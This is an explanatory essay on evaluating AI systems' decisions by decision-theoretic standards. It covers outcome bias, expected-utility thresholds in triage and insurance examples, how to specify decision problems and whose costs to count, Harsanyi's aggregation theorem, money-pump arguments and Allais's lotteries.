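# Evaluating and improving AI decisions by the standards of decision theory

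## What makes a decision good, apart from how it turns out

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. It starts from the premise that a choice should depend on what the chooser believes about the world and how much it values each possible outcome. This applies to a hospital or a computer program as much as to a person. Researchers now use the theory to judge language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that people have begun to consult about diagnoses, insurance claims and other uncertain matters.

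To judge a decision this way, an evaluator has to separate it from its outcome, because the chooser acts before the uncertainty resolves and luck affects the result. Driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely. If a surgeon recommends an operation with excellent odds and the patient dies, the death alone doesn't make the recommendation a bad decision. The decision analyst Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that the verdict on a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome", and he called the point elementary, though people find it hard to stick to.

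### Outcome bias

The best-known evidence comes from Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They described medical decisions to 20 students and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each one, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead. The questionnaire included two versions of this case, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. The physician knew the same things in both, but the same students gave an average rating of 0.85 in the first and −0.05 in the second.

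The students have a reasonable defence. If we don't know what a physician knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the physician missed something. Outcomes also help us estimate the odds in similar later cases. Baron and Hershey accept both points, so they ran further experiments where these points applied less. In one, a fair roulette wheel determined the outcome. A man's choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 was rated 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale that now ran from 30 to −30.

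Another experiment paired the better decision with the worse outcome. Students imagined a classmate choosing which of two decks to draw a card from, with $20 for each of them if the card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. Suppose the classmate tries the unknown deck first and then switches to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card is a reason to think the unknown deck is short of red cards. A classmate who switches after losing has therefore chosen better than one who switches after winning. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

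The bypass result came from only twenty students, but larger samples show the same pattern. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, shows a gap in the same direction, but its two versions also gave different death rates, so the gap may not be due to the outcome alone.

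Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, which made the bias look like a failure to follow a standard people already hold. In the replication, however, only 44 participants said outcomes should not count, and they showed the bias too. Most people may have a different standard, in which case the decision theorist has to argue for this one rather than assume people share it.

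Language models can make a related mistake and pass it on to later sessions. Many AI agents, models that do multi-step jobs with software tools, write themselves lessons after each run and read them before the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this practice on 256 simulated tasks, each with a better tool that had worked in 80–93% of past runs and a worse one that had worked in 50–70%. In a scripted earlier run, the agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record of both tools and picked one for the next run. Sessions given the lesson picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions given an irrelevant note.

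Six of the eleven models showed the effect clearly, and in the other five it was small or absent. It was also much weaker when the record included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could be a sign that the tool was currently broken, so avoiding the tool was not clearly an error.

### What an answer key can settle

The usual way to test an AI system is to collect cases with known answers and count how often the system's answers match them. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) explains why this is not enough to evaluate decisions, using the example of a system that sends insurance claims either to ordinary handling or to a specialist.

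The insurer may have no correct answers to compare the system's decisions against, because a claim can take months or years to resolve. Experts can sometimes supply the labels, but their time is expensive, and the insurer needs more of it whenever the system or the business changes. Experts also disagree, so a label may record only one adjuster's opinion or the local office's past practice. If the insurer instead bases its labels on what eventually happened, they partly reflect luck, because a careless decision to approve a claim counts as correct whenever the claim happens to settle without trouble.

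A companion paper, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026), gives conditions under which outcomes would fairly measure decision quality. The chooser would need the right incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. Some controlled settings come close to meeting these conditions, but an insurance desk mostly doesn't. Helzner also points out that a system can disagree with an answer key and still be perfectly consistent, if its beliefs and values differ from those behind the key.

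Labels are still necessary. A medical system could be completely consistent while treating chest pain as never a sign of illness, and only a record of what happened to real patients would reveal the error. Luck is also much less of a problem when many decisions are assessed together. One death is weak evidence about the quality of one decision, but if a system gives each of a thousand patients a 3% probability of being ill and 150 turn out to be ill, bad luck can't explain the difference and the system's probabilities are wrong.

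### The expected-utility rule

If outcomes and answer keys alone can't show whether a decision was good, an evaluator needs a standard that applies when the choice is made. That standard has to be normative, meaning it concerns how a chooser ought to decide, whereas descriptive theories concern how people do decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility has served in both roles, often as a description in classical economics and as a norm in philosophy, which makes the two easy to confuse.

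Prospect theory describes how people make decisions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 to explain, for example, why people take bigger risks when they feel they are losing than when they feel they are ahead. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports finding the same pattern in language models. This is useful to know, but a close fit to prospect theory shows only that a model chooses as people do. As Helzner points out, swapping in a descriptive theory would still produce a number, but it would measure something other than the quality of the decisions.

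The most widely used normative standard is subjective expected utility, or SEU. It needs four ingredients:

- the actions open to the chooser;
- the states the world might be in, exactly one of which is the real one;
- the chooser's beliefs, as a probability for each state, given the evidence at hand;
- a utility for each action in each state, which is a number for how good the result would be.

To score an action, multiply its utility in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results. Then choose the action with the highest total. In symbols, for an action *a* and states *s*:

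SEU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), summing over all the states *s*.

In subjective expected utility (SEU), "subjective" means that the probabilities are the chooser's own. If two actions tie for the highest expected utility, the rule permits either. Harms are often easier to measure than benefits, and then a loss replaces the utility and the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. The chooser doesn't have to calculate expected utility, or even have the concept. An encyclopedia article, *Decision Theory*, describes SEU as a way of assessing what a decision procedure produces, whatever the procedure is. An evaluator can therefore apply the rule to an AI model's choices without knowing what went on inside the model. Philosophers and economists dispute whether SEU is the right rule in every setting, but it is precise enough to work with.

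### A triage system at work

Suppose an AI system sees patients' records and may discharge a patient, treat the patient, or refer the patient to a specialist. There are two states, ill and healthy. Missing an illness costs 10, treating a healthy person costs 1, and a referral costs 0.5 whoever the patient is. The other combinations cost nothing. (The units are arbitrary. Only the ratios affect the choice, so doubling every cost would change nothing.)

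| Action | Cost if ill | Cost if healthy | Expected loss at an 8% chance of illness | Expected loss at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Treat | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Refer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a patient has an 8% chance of illness, discharge has an expected loss of 0.08 × 10 = 0.80. Treatment is unnecessary if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is 0.92 × 1 = 0.92. Referral has a loss of 0.50 whether or not the patient is ill. The system should refer the patient because referral has the lowest expected loss.

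The same calculation gives a rule for every patient. If *p* is the probability of illness, the expected loss is 10*p* for discharge, 1 − *p* for treatment, and 0.5 for referral. Discharge has a lower expected loss than referral when 10*p* < 0.5, and treatment does when 1 − *p* < 0.5. So the system should discharge patients when *p* is below 5%, treat them when it is above 50%, and refer them in between. If no specialist were available, discharge and treatment would have equal expected losses where 10*p* = 1 − *p*, at *p* = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The system should then discharge the patient at 8% instead of referring them, so whether discharge is a good decision for that patient depends on which other options are available.

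*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure, with costs for a false negative, a false positive and a deferral, to study how language models handle diagnoses. The lower threshold is the ratio of the deferral cost to the false-negative cost, and the upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the deferral cost to the false-positive cost. If the cost of a referral in the example rises above about 0.91, the middle band disappears, because one of the other two actions then always has a lower expected cost.

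If a patient has a 3% chance of being ill, discharge has an expected loss of 0.30 and referral 0.50, so the system sends the patient home. Even if the patient turns out to be ill, for a loss of 10, the decision was correct. Out of 100 such patients, about three will be ill, and discharging all 100 has an expected loss of 30, compared with 50 for referring them all and 97 for treating them all. The three missed cases are awful, but the 30 already includes them. An evaluator who marks them as errors and lowers the discharge threshold until they stop will end up with a policy that has a higher expected loss.

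When patients have an 8% chance of being ill, measuring accuracy against a key built from final diagnoses can rank a worse system above a better one. In hindsight, the best action is to discharge a healthy patient and treat an ill one. Referral is never the best action in hindsight, because it always incurs a loss of 0.5 and one of the other actions would have incurred none. A system that discharges 100 such patients therefore agrees with the key about 92 times and has an expected loss of 80, while a system that refers them all never agrees with the key but has a loss of only 50.

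### Four questions for an evaluator

Suppose the system discharges a patient whose records support an 8% chance of illness. With the costs above, the expected loss is 0.30 higher than for the best action, a difference that decision theorists call regret. But the discharge alone doesn't show what went wrong. The system may have put the chance of illness at 3% and acted sensibly on that bad estimate. Or it may have had the right probability but set the cost of a missed illness at 5, which lowers the expected loss of discharge to 0.40 and makes discharge the best action. Yamin and colleagues note that the same choice can fit different costs under different beliefs, so they ask each model for its probability separately from its decision. An evaluator has four things to find out.

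*Are the beliefs coherent and accurate?* Beliefs are coherent when their probabilities are consistent with each other. A system that gives a patient an 8% chance of being ill and a 95% chance of being healthy is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. Anyone can see this without knowing anything about the patient. Probabilities of 8% and 92% are coherent, but they would be inaccurate if a fifth of such patients were ill. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes tests of coherence that don't require knowing the correct answers, but he states that checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, still requires real outcomes.

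A good decision should come from consistent preferences. A system fails this standard if, for patients with the same chance of illness, it prefers referral to treatment, treatment to discharge, and discharge to referral. No assignment of utilities to the outcomes is compatible with all three preferences.

A good decision follows from the system's beliefs and preferences together. A system might state the right probability, judge correctly how bad each error would be, and still discharge the patient when those judgments favor keeping them in hospital. Andrews treats this as a separate test because a model can have coherent probabilities and orderly preferences and still fail to combine them.

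Tests of coherence cannot show whether a system's aims are the right ones. A system that treated a missed illness as one-tenth as bad as a needless treatment would send home a patient with a 90% chance of being ill, and it could still pass every such test. Andrews says that a model may satisfy all of his own tests with terrible beliefs and terrible goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the normative theory a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The judgement that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a needless treatment has to come from elsewhere, primarily from the people on whose behalf the system decides.

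## Stating the decision problem and whose aims count

The triage example supplied the actions, probabilities and losses. An evaluator of a real system has to specify these before scoring anything, and a lot of published research leaves some of them out. The clearest instructions come from research on human decisions. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) defines a decision problem for researchers who study how people use charts, forecasts and AI recommendations. The definition also works for AI systems, with a few changes.

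### Writing down the problem

For an AI system, the definition gives an evaluator five things to write down:

1. The possible states of the world.
2. The actions the system can take. Deferring to a person, asking for more information and doing nothing belong on the list if the system can do them.
3. The evidence the system sees in each case.
4. How the cases are drawn, meaning how common each state is and how often each piece of evidence comes with it.
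5. The payoff of each action in each state.

Hullman and colleagues use the example of a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may be late, with these payoffs in dollars:

| Action | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | 0.80 |

If *p* is the chance of a delay, the expected payoff is 0.5 − 1.5*p* for booking and −0.5 + 1.3*p* for not booking. Booking is better when *p* is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. Not booking has its own payoffs, even though it sounds like doing nothing, and it loses 50 cents if the flight would have been on time.

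The right decision can depend on how cases are selected, even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose an app shows a warning for 60% of delayed flights and 20% of punctual ones. If 20% of all flights are late, then 12% of all flights are late and have a warning, while 16% are punctual and have one. A flight with a warning therefore has a 12/28, or 43%, chance of delay, and the traveller shouldn't book it. If only 10% of flights are late, the same warning means a 25% chance of delay, and the traveller should book. Evaluators often include extra rare cases in a test set to have enough of them. A system that assumes the ordinary rate will then seem to underestimate the risk, even if it would do well in normal use.

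Leaving an action off the list causes a different error. At a 43% chance of delay, the traveller's best choice is not to book, with an expected payoff of about 6 cents. If a phone call could settle whether the flight will be late, the traveller could pick the right action every time and expect about 63 cents. The call is worth making at any price below 57 cents. An evaluator who accepts only "book" or "don't book" would record a system's request to make the call as a failure to answer.

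The evaluator also has to name the rule that determines the best action given all this. Helzner (2026), in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, points out that different rules can recommend different actions. Expected utility recommends booking when the chance of delay is low. A rule that guards against the worst outcome would never recommend booking, because the worst result of booking is −1 and the worst result of not booking is −0.50. Helzner also notes that a graded score of how closely a system follows the rule comes from a statistical model fitted to the system's choices. The score depends on that model's assumptions, so an evaluator who uses one has to report them too.

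### What the subject needs to know

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a subject's decisions biased only if the subject received enough information for a perfectly rational agent to work out the best action. Otherwise subjects have to guess the missing information, and researchers can't tell a bad reasoner from a good one who guessed differently. A traveller who books despite the warning may believe that 10% of flights are late, when 20% are late in the researchers' sample.

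Most of the 46 studies they checked, all on AI-assisted decisions and published between 2018 and 2021, fail this condition. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste, such as film recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one experimental condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Another 4 published too little detail to tell. Jessica Hullman's (2024) blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* quotes an early draft with a lower count, 6 of 35. Payoffs were also a problem, as only 7 of the 39 studies clearly judged participants by the same scoring rule they had used to reward them.

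In one of the paper's invented examples, a study asks participants a question that has no right answer. They see an election forecast and say whether they would vote, and they earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting costs nothing and the simulation ignores their votes, so neither choice is better, and the researchers can't conclude that one way of displaying the forecast leads to better decisions. Charging 25 cents to vote would create a right answer, but it would always be not to vote, which is useless for studying elections.

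Some researchers leave out details of the decision problem on purpose because people outside the laboratory rely on their own experience. Hullman replies that people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment, so a mixture of their guesses is a poor guide to what they do elsewhere. I think underspecified studies can still be useful, and her paper doesn't claim otherwise. A randomised study can still show that access to an AI raises accuracy, though it can't show that the people without access were deciding badly.

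The same argument applies to AI systems because it concerns what a researcher can infer from a choice, whoever makes it. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a properly specified test. Its prompts contain past cases and a table of the loss from each type of error, and the model has to decide whether to give a new case a positive label. In a separate prompt, the model has to give the probability of a positive label and is told that reporting its actual estimate will get it the best expected score.

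Researchers can pay people according to their scores, but for a language model the scoring rule is just another instruction. If a prompt about flights leaves out the rate of delays, a model may use a rate it learned in training, and the evaluator is then testing that rate along with the model's reasoning. An airline may well want to test such knowledge, but it should then describe a failure as a wrong belief about flights. A model, like a person, can also misread a complete prompt, so it helps to ask it to restate the actions and costs before blaming its reasoning.

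### Whose costs to use

The payoffs are the hardest part to specify because they often differ among the people involved. In the insurance example, a system sends each claim to ordinary handling or to a specialist. Suppose a needless referral costs 1 and correct handling costs nothing. If sending a complex claim to ordinary handling costs *M*, referral is better when the chance of complexity is above 1/(1 + *M*). The table applies this rule, using made-up costs for four parties, to a claim that had a 22% chance of being complex and that the system sent to ordinary handling.

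| Whose costs | Cost of missing a complex claim | Refer above | Verdict at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, inferred from its choices | 2 | 33% | Correct |
| The adjuster who uses the system | 3 | 25% | Correct |
| The insurer that deploys it | 4 | 20% | Mistake |
| The claimant | 9 | 10% | Mistake |

All four verdicts use the same probability and the same rule, so an evaluator who reports only that the system "made a mistake" has left out what makes the verdicts differ.

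The right row depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The model's own utilities are right for testing whether its choices are consistent, or for predicting what it will do next. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) takes this approach with models that accept or decline contracts. Its definition of a rational choice assumes only that more profit is better than less, and allows any attitude to risk. The models' choices were roughly rational in this sense, given their own estimates of success. But a model that meets this standard could still take far more risk than a company wants.

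To judge whether a system serves its principal, the party it decides for, an evaluator needs that party's utilities. At the insurance desk, the principal is the insurer, which the adjuster also works for. For a personal assistant, it would normally be the user. It is less clear how to count claimants, who didn't appoint the system but bear much of the loss when it gets a claim wrong. A system that ignored their interests could still pass every test of coherence. I would therefore score the system by the insurer's costs, and also report the result of judging it by the claimants' interests wherever the two differ.

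The condition from Hullman and colleagues still applies whichever costs the evaluator uses. If the prompt never mentions the insurer's costs, a "mistake" at 22% shows only that the model's default values differ from the insurer's. That is useful to an insurer that plans to run the model without stating its costs, but it isn't evidence of poor reasoning. A better test of reasoning states the costs in the prompt and then changes them. If the cost of a missed complex claim goes up, the model should refer more claims.

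### Getting a cost ratio from a principal

Few managers could say offhand that a missed complex claim is four times as bad as a needless referral. It is easier to ask them about particular claims and look for the probability of a claim being complex at which they can't choose whether to refer it.

Suppose a manager would refer a claim with a 50% chance of being complex and send one with a 5% chance to ordinary handling. The evaluator asks the manager about probabilities in between. She would refer at 30%, would not refer at 15%, and has no preference at 20%. The two actions therefore have equal expected costs at 20%, so 0.20 × the cost of a miss = 0.80 × the cost of a needless referral, and a miss costs 4 times as much as a needless referral. In general, if she is indifferent at probability *p*, a miss costs (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much.

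This formula assumes that handling either kind of claim correctly causes no loss. If it does cause a loss, the ratio compares how much better the right choice is than the wrong one in each state. In the flight example, the right choice is better by 1.80 if the flight is late and by 1.00 if it is on time, which gives the same 36% threshold as before (1/2.8).

When the probability is low, a small error in the indifference point changes the implied ratio a lot. An indifference point of 2% implies a ratio of 49, while 1% implies 99, and I doubt many people have a consistent sense of the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk.

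One way to check the answer is to ask the manager about the outcomes directly. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate the method with someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana gets a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has a utility of 0.7. For the manager, correct handling has a utility of 1 and a missed complex claim has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a certain needless referral and a gamble with a 75% chance of correct handling and a 25% chance of a miss, the referral has a utility of 0.75. Compared with correct handling, a miss loses 1 and a needless referral loses 0.25, so the ratio is again 4.

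If the two methods give very different ratios, the manager hasn't settled what she wants, and the evaluator shouldn't pick whichever number is more convenient. She may also be unable to choose anywhere between 15% and 25%, which gives a range of ratios from 3 to about 5.7. The evaluator can still judge the system on claims outside that 15% to 25% range.

### When principals disagree

Suppose the insurer agrees to treat claimants as principals too. The insurer's threshold for referral is 20% and the claimants' is 10%. Both want a claim referred if it has a 22% chance of being complex, but only the claimants want one referred at 15%.

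The best-known result on combining such preferences is the aggregation theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It assumes that each person's preferences and the overall ranking of options all follow expected utility. It also assumes a Pareto condition, under which an option that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

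Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with a two-person example. Ann's utility for an apple is *a* and Bob's utility for a strawberry is *s*, each on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. On the overall scale, giving each person a coconut scores 0 and giving each a banana scores 1. We want to find *x*, the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

1. Compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives both people their fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same 50% chance of their own fruit either way, so by the Pareto condition the flips are equally good.
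2. The flip where they win or lose together is worth half of *x*.
3. Let *w* be the overall value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a chance *a* of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), and Bob gets a coconut regardless. So an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth *a* × *w*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth *s* × *v*, where *v* is the overall value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann.
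4. The flip where only one of them wins is therefore worth half of *aw* + *sv*. Since the flips are equally good, *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

At the insurance desk, weighting the insurer's and the claimant's losses equally makes a missed complex claim (4 + 9)/(1 + 1) = 6.5 times as bad as a needless referral, so the system should refer a claim when its probability of being complex is above about 13%. If the insurer's losses count three times as much, the ratio is 5.25 and the threshold is 16%. A claim with a 15% probability of being complex therefore goes to a specialist under equal weights but gets ordinary handling when the insurer's losses count more. The theorem doesn't determine which weights are right. Setting the loss from a needless referral at 1 for both parties was also a choice, because a delay might hurt a claimant much more than it hurts an insurer.

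A serious objection to the theorem is that people can agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose the insurer and a claimants' group are offered a new settlement scheme. The insurer thinks there's an 80% chance that it will lower payouts, and the claimants think there's an 80% chance that it will raise them. Whoever is right gains 1, the other loses 1, and the scheme costs each side 0.1 to set up. Each side expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so both favour the scheme and the Pareto condition recommends it. But with equal weights, their combined gain is −0.2 whichever side is right.

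Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, respond by limiting the Pareto condition to choices that rest on shared beliefs. They prove that the group's utilities and probabilities are then both weighted combinations of the members' own. I find this convincing, and it suggests settling the probabilities first, from records of past claims if possible, and then asking the principals only about costs.

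### What counts as one decision-maker

Tests of coherence compare a system's choices with each other, so the evaluator has to decide which choices to group together. If one doctor prefers surgery to drugs and another prefers drugs to surgery, neither is inconsistent. Similarly, a model's preferences can differ when one prompt tells it to act as a cautious clinician and another tells it to act as a hospital administrator. Pooling its answers could produce a contradiction that isn't present in the answers from either role alone.

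*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) gives a reason to define the decision-maker narrowly. It scores language models' beliefs and actions at each decision in games with hidden information, and whether those scores can be interpreted depends on the combination of model, prompt and decoding. Decoding is how a program picks each next word from the model's probabilities, often with some randomness. The evaluator should therefore record the model's version, its standing instructions, any assigned role and the sampling settings, and keep them fixed during a test. The evaluator should also record the system's tools and memory, since they change what it knows.

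When a system's answers are randomly sampled, one answer isn't enough to describe how it decides. Suppose a system refers the 22% claim in 70 runs out of 100. Under the insurer's costs, the expected cost is 0.88 for ordinary handling and 0.78 for referral, so each of the other 30 runs loses 0.10 in expectation. The average loss across all 100 runs is 0.03 per claim, which is more informative than judging only the first answer.

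Sometimes the decision-maker should be defined more broadly. If an insurer runs two prompts on the same stream of claims, it pays for any inconsistency between them, so it should treat both prompts together as one decision-maker. But the evaluator needs to settle this before looking at the results. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a contradiction by treating the system as two decision-makers.

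Wording needs separate treatment because rewording a problem shouldn't change the preferences a system acts on. "A 22% chance of being complex" and "22 out of 100 claims like this one turn out to be complex" describe the same problem, so a system with stable beliefs and preferences should treat them alike. If a system refers the claim under only one wording, a researcher who tried only one would mistake an effect of the wording for a preference.

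The evaluator should therefore word each problem in several ways and vary the order and labels of the options. Each version must carry the same information. A system may be right to respond differently to "22%" and "This claim looks riskier than usual", because they carry different information. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses five shuffles of the data for each probability and averages the model's answers. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the model's belief but hides how much the answers varied, so a test of coherence should also report their spread.

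Running each wording many times separates the effect of the wording from random variation. If a system refers a claim in 19 of 20 runs under one wording and 4 of 20 under another, random variation is a poor explanation for the difference. Choosing claims well away from the threshold also helps. At exactly 20% the insurer is indifferent, so a system that switches between the actions has done nothing wrong, but at 40% it should refer the claim under every wording.

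## Choosing a rule for risk, ambiguity and incomparable options

Expected utility was easy to apply in the triage and insurance examples because the triage system had a single probability of illness for each patient and the insurer could put a number on every mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Each has led to rival rules. Before marking a system down for departing from expected utility, an evaluator needs to know whether it made a mistake or followed another defensible rule.

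### The axioms behind expected utility

The main argument for expected utility starts from axioms, which are conditions on what a rational chooser can prefer. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set in 1944, for options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works with a standard version that has four axioms:

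- *Completeness:* for any two options, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* a chooser who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity:* if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. So no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any gain.
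- *Independence:* a chooser who prefers X to Y also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, if the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the chooser always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. For example, the insurance manager was indifferent between a needless referral and a 75% chance of correct handling. Completeness means she can compare the referral with any such gamble. Continuity means she finds one of those gambles exactly as good as the referral, and independence lets the evaluator use the referral's resulting utility of 0.75 inside any larger gamble.

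These axioms take the probabilities as given, but an insurance desk has to estimate them. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published axioms that don't require probabilities as a starting point. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that his approach yields subjective probabilities and utilities together. The chooser ranks acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. Suppose she prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays $100 if it snows. The prize is the same, so she must consider rain more likely. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, a single set of probabilities fits all such comparisons.

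Savage's most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle, which serves the same purpose as the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event doesn't occur, that outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. A traveller comparing two insurance policies that pay nothing if the flight is on time should look only at what they pay if it is late. He also assumes that the act doesn't influence the state, which is doubtful when someone can predict the choice, as in Newcomb's problem.

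Andrews notes that Savage's theory covers every conceivable comparison, whereas an evaluator sees only a finite number of choices. Some axioms, including continuity, place no restriction on choices from a finite set of options. A test can therefore show that a system violates transitivity or independence, but not that it violates continuity.

### Money pumps

The most concrete defence of the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson's opening example is a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts:

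- A, a full professorship at $5,000;
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500;
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She starts with A, and a corrupt dean sells her three exchanges:

1. She pays $20 to swap A for C.
2. She pays $20 to swap C for B.
3. She pays $20 to swap B for A.

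She now has the contract she started with and $60 less. This is a money pump, a term that goes back to a 1965 paper by Ward Edwards and two colleagues.

The candidate has a good reply, which is to look ahead. Suppose she knows that three offers are coming and only the last has a fee. She would pay that fee to swap B for A, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A minus the fee. She prefers C to that, so she swaps A for C at the first offer, refuses the second, and loses nothing.

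Gustafsson accepts this reply and rearranges the offers. In his Upfront Money Pump, the candidate keeps A until she accepts an offer, which ends the dealing. The fee is small enough that she still prefers A minus the fee to B. She works out her choices from the last offer to the first, so the table is easiest to follow from the bottom up.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
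| First | A minus a small fee | B, because she would accept the second offer | Accept |
| Second | B | C, because she would accept the third offer | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

She pays to keep A, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers. In this version, she pays because she looks ahead. The version also avoids a weakness in earlier repairs, which assumed that a person would keep choosing rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. It doesn't need that assumption because the offers end once she accepts one. If small changes in money don't affect her cycle of preferences, a longer series of offers can cost her more than $1,000,000.

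She might instead resolve to refuse every offer, and Gustafsson considers several ways this could work. If she still prefers C to A at the third offer, keeping her resolution means taking what she likes less, which no longer serves any of her aims. If she stops preferring C, she avoids exploitation only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument. If she binds herself so that she can't accept later offers, she has used an option that the original problem didn't include, and the dean could charge for it. If she hates being exploited, he replies that this won't change her choices at the second and third offers, where there is no fee. She can therefore foresee at the first offer that refusing won't leave her with A, and he thinks it irrational to turn down the deal because of an option she won't end up taking.

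Binding is more realistic for software than for a job candidate. A developer could block any series of trades that would return a system to an earlier holding with less money. That would prevent the loss, but the system would still have no best choice when A, B and C are all available, because each is worse than one of the others.

Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and he doesn't claim that such exploiters are common. An engineer can reasonably reject his assumption and ask how often a system will face such a series of offers. A money pump is good evidence that preferences conflict, but weak evidence of how much a system will lose from the conflict in practice.

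Money-pump arguments also support some axioms more strongly than others. Someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, may still prefer three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences, and Gustafsson's argument against them assumes completeness. His full argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

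### Allais's lotteries

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that conflict with independence but seem reasonable to many people. They can be illustrated with a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
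| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, because they don't want to risk a guaranteed million. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably win nothing either way and L4 has the bigger prize. But L1 and L2 differ only on the first 11 tickets, and on those tickets L1 is identical to L3, and L2 is identical to L4.

No utilities can explain both choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. Preferring L1 to L2 means that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), once the 89 shared tickets cancel out. Preferring L4 to L3 means the reverse.

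Expected utility allows caution about money. If a second million adds less utility than the first, a certain million is better than a coin flip for two million. But the theory rules out letting the 89 shared tickets affect the choice.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three responses: calling the choices irrational, redescribing the outcomes, or rejecting expected utility, as Buchak does. A redescription might count "nothing, after giving up a certain million" as worse than plain nothing. This removes the conflict, but if a theorist may redescribe outcomes without limit, no choice can violate an axiom.

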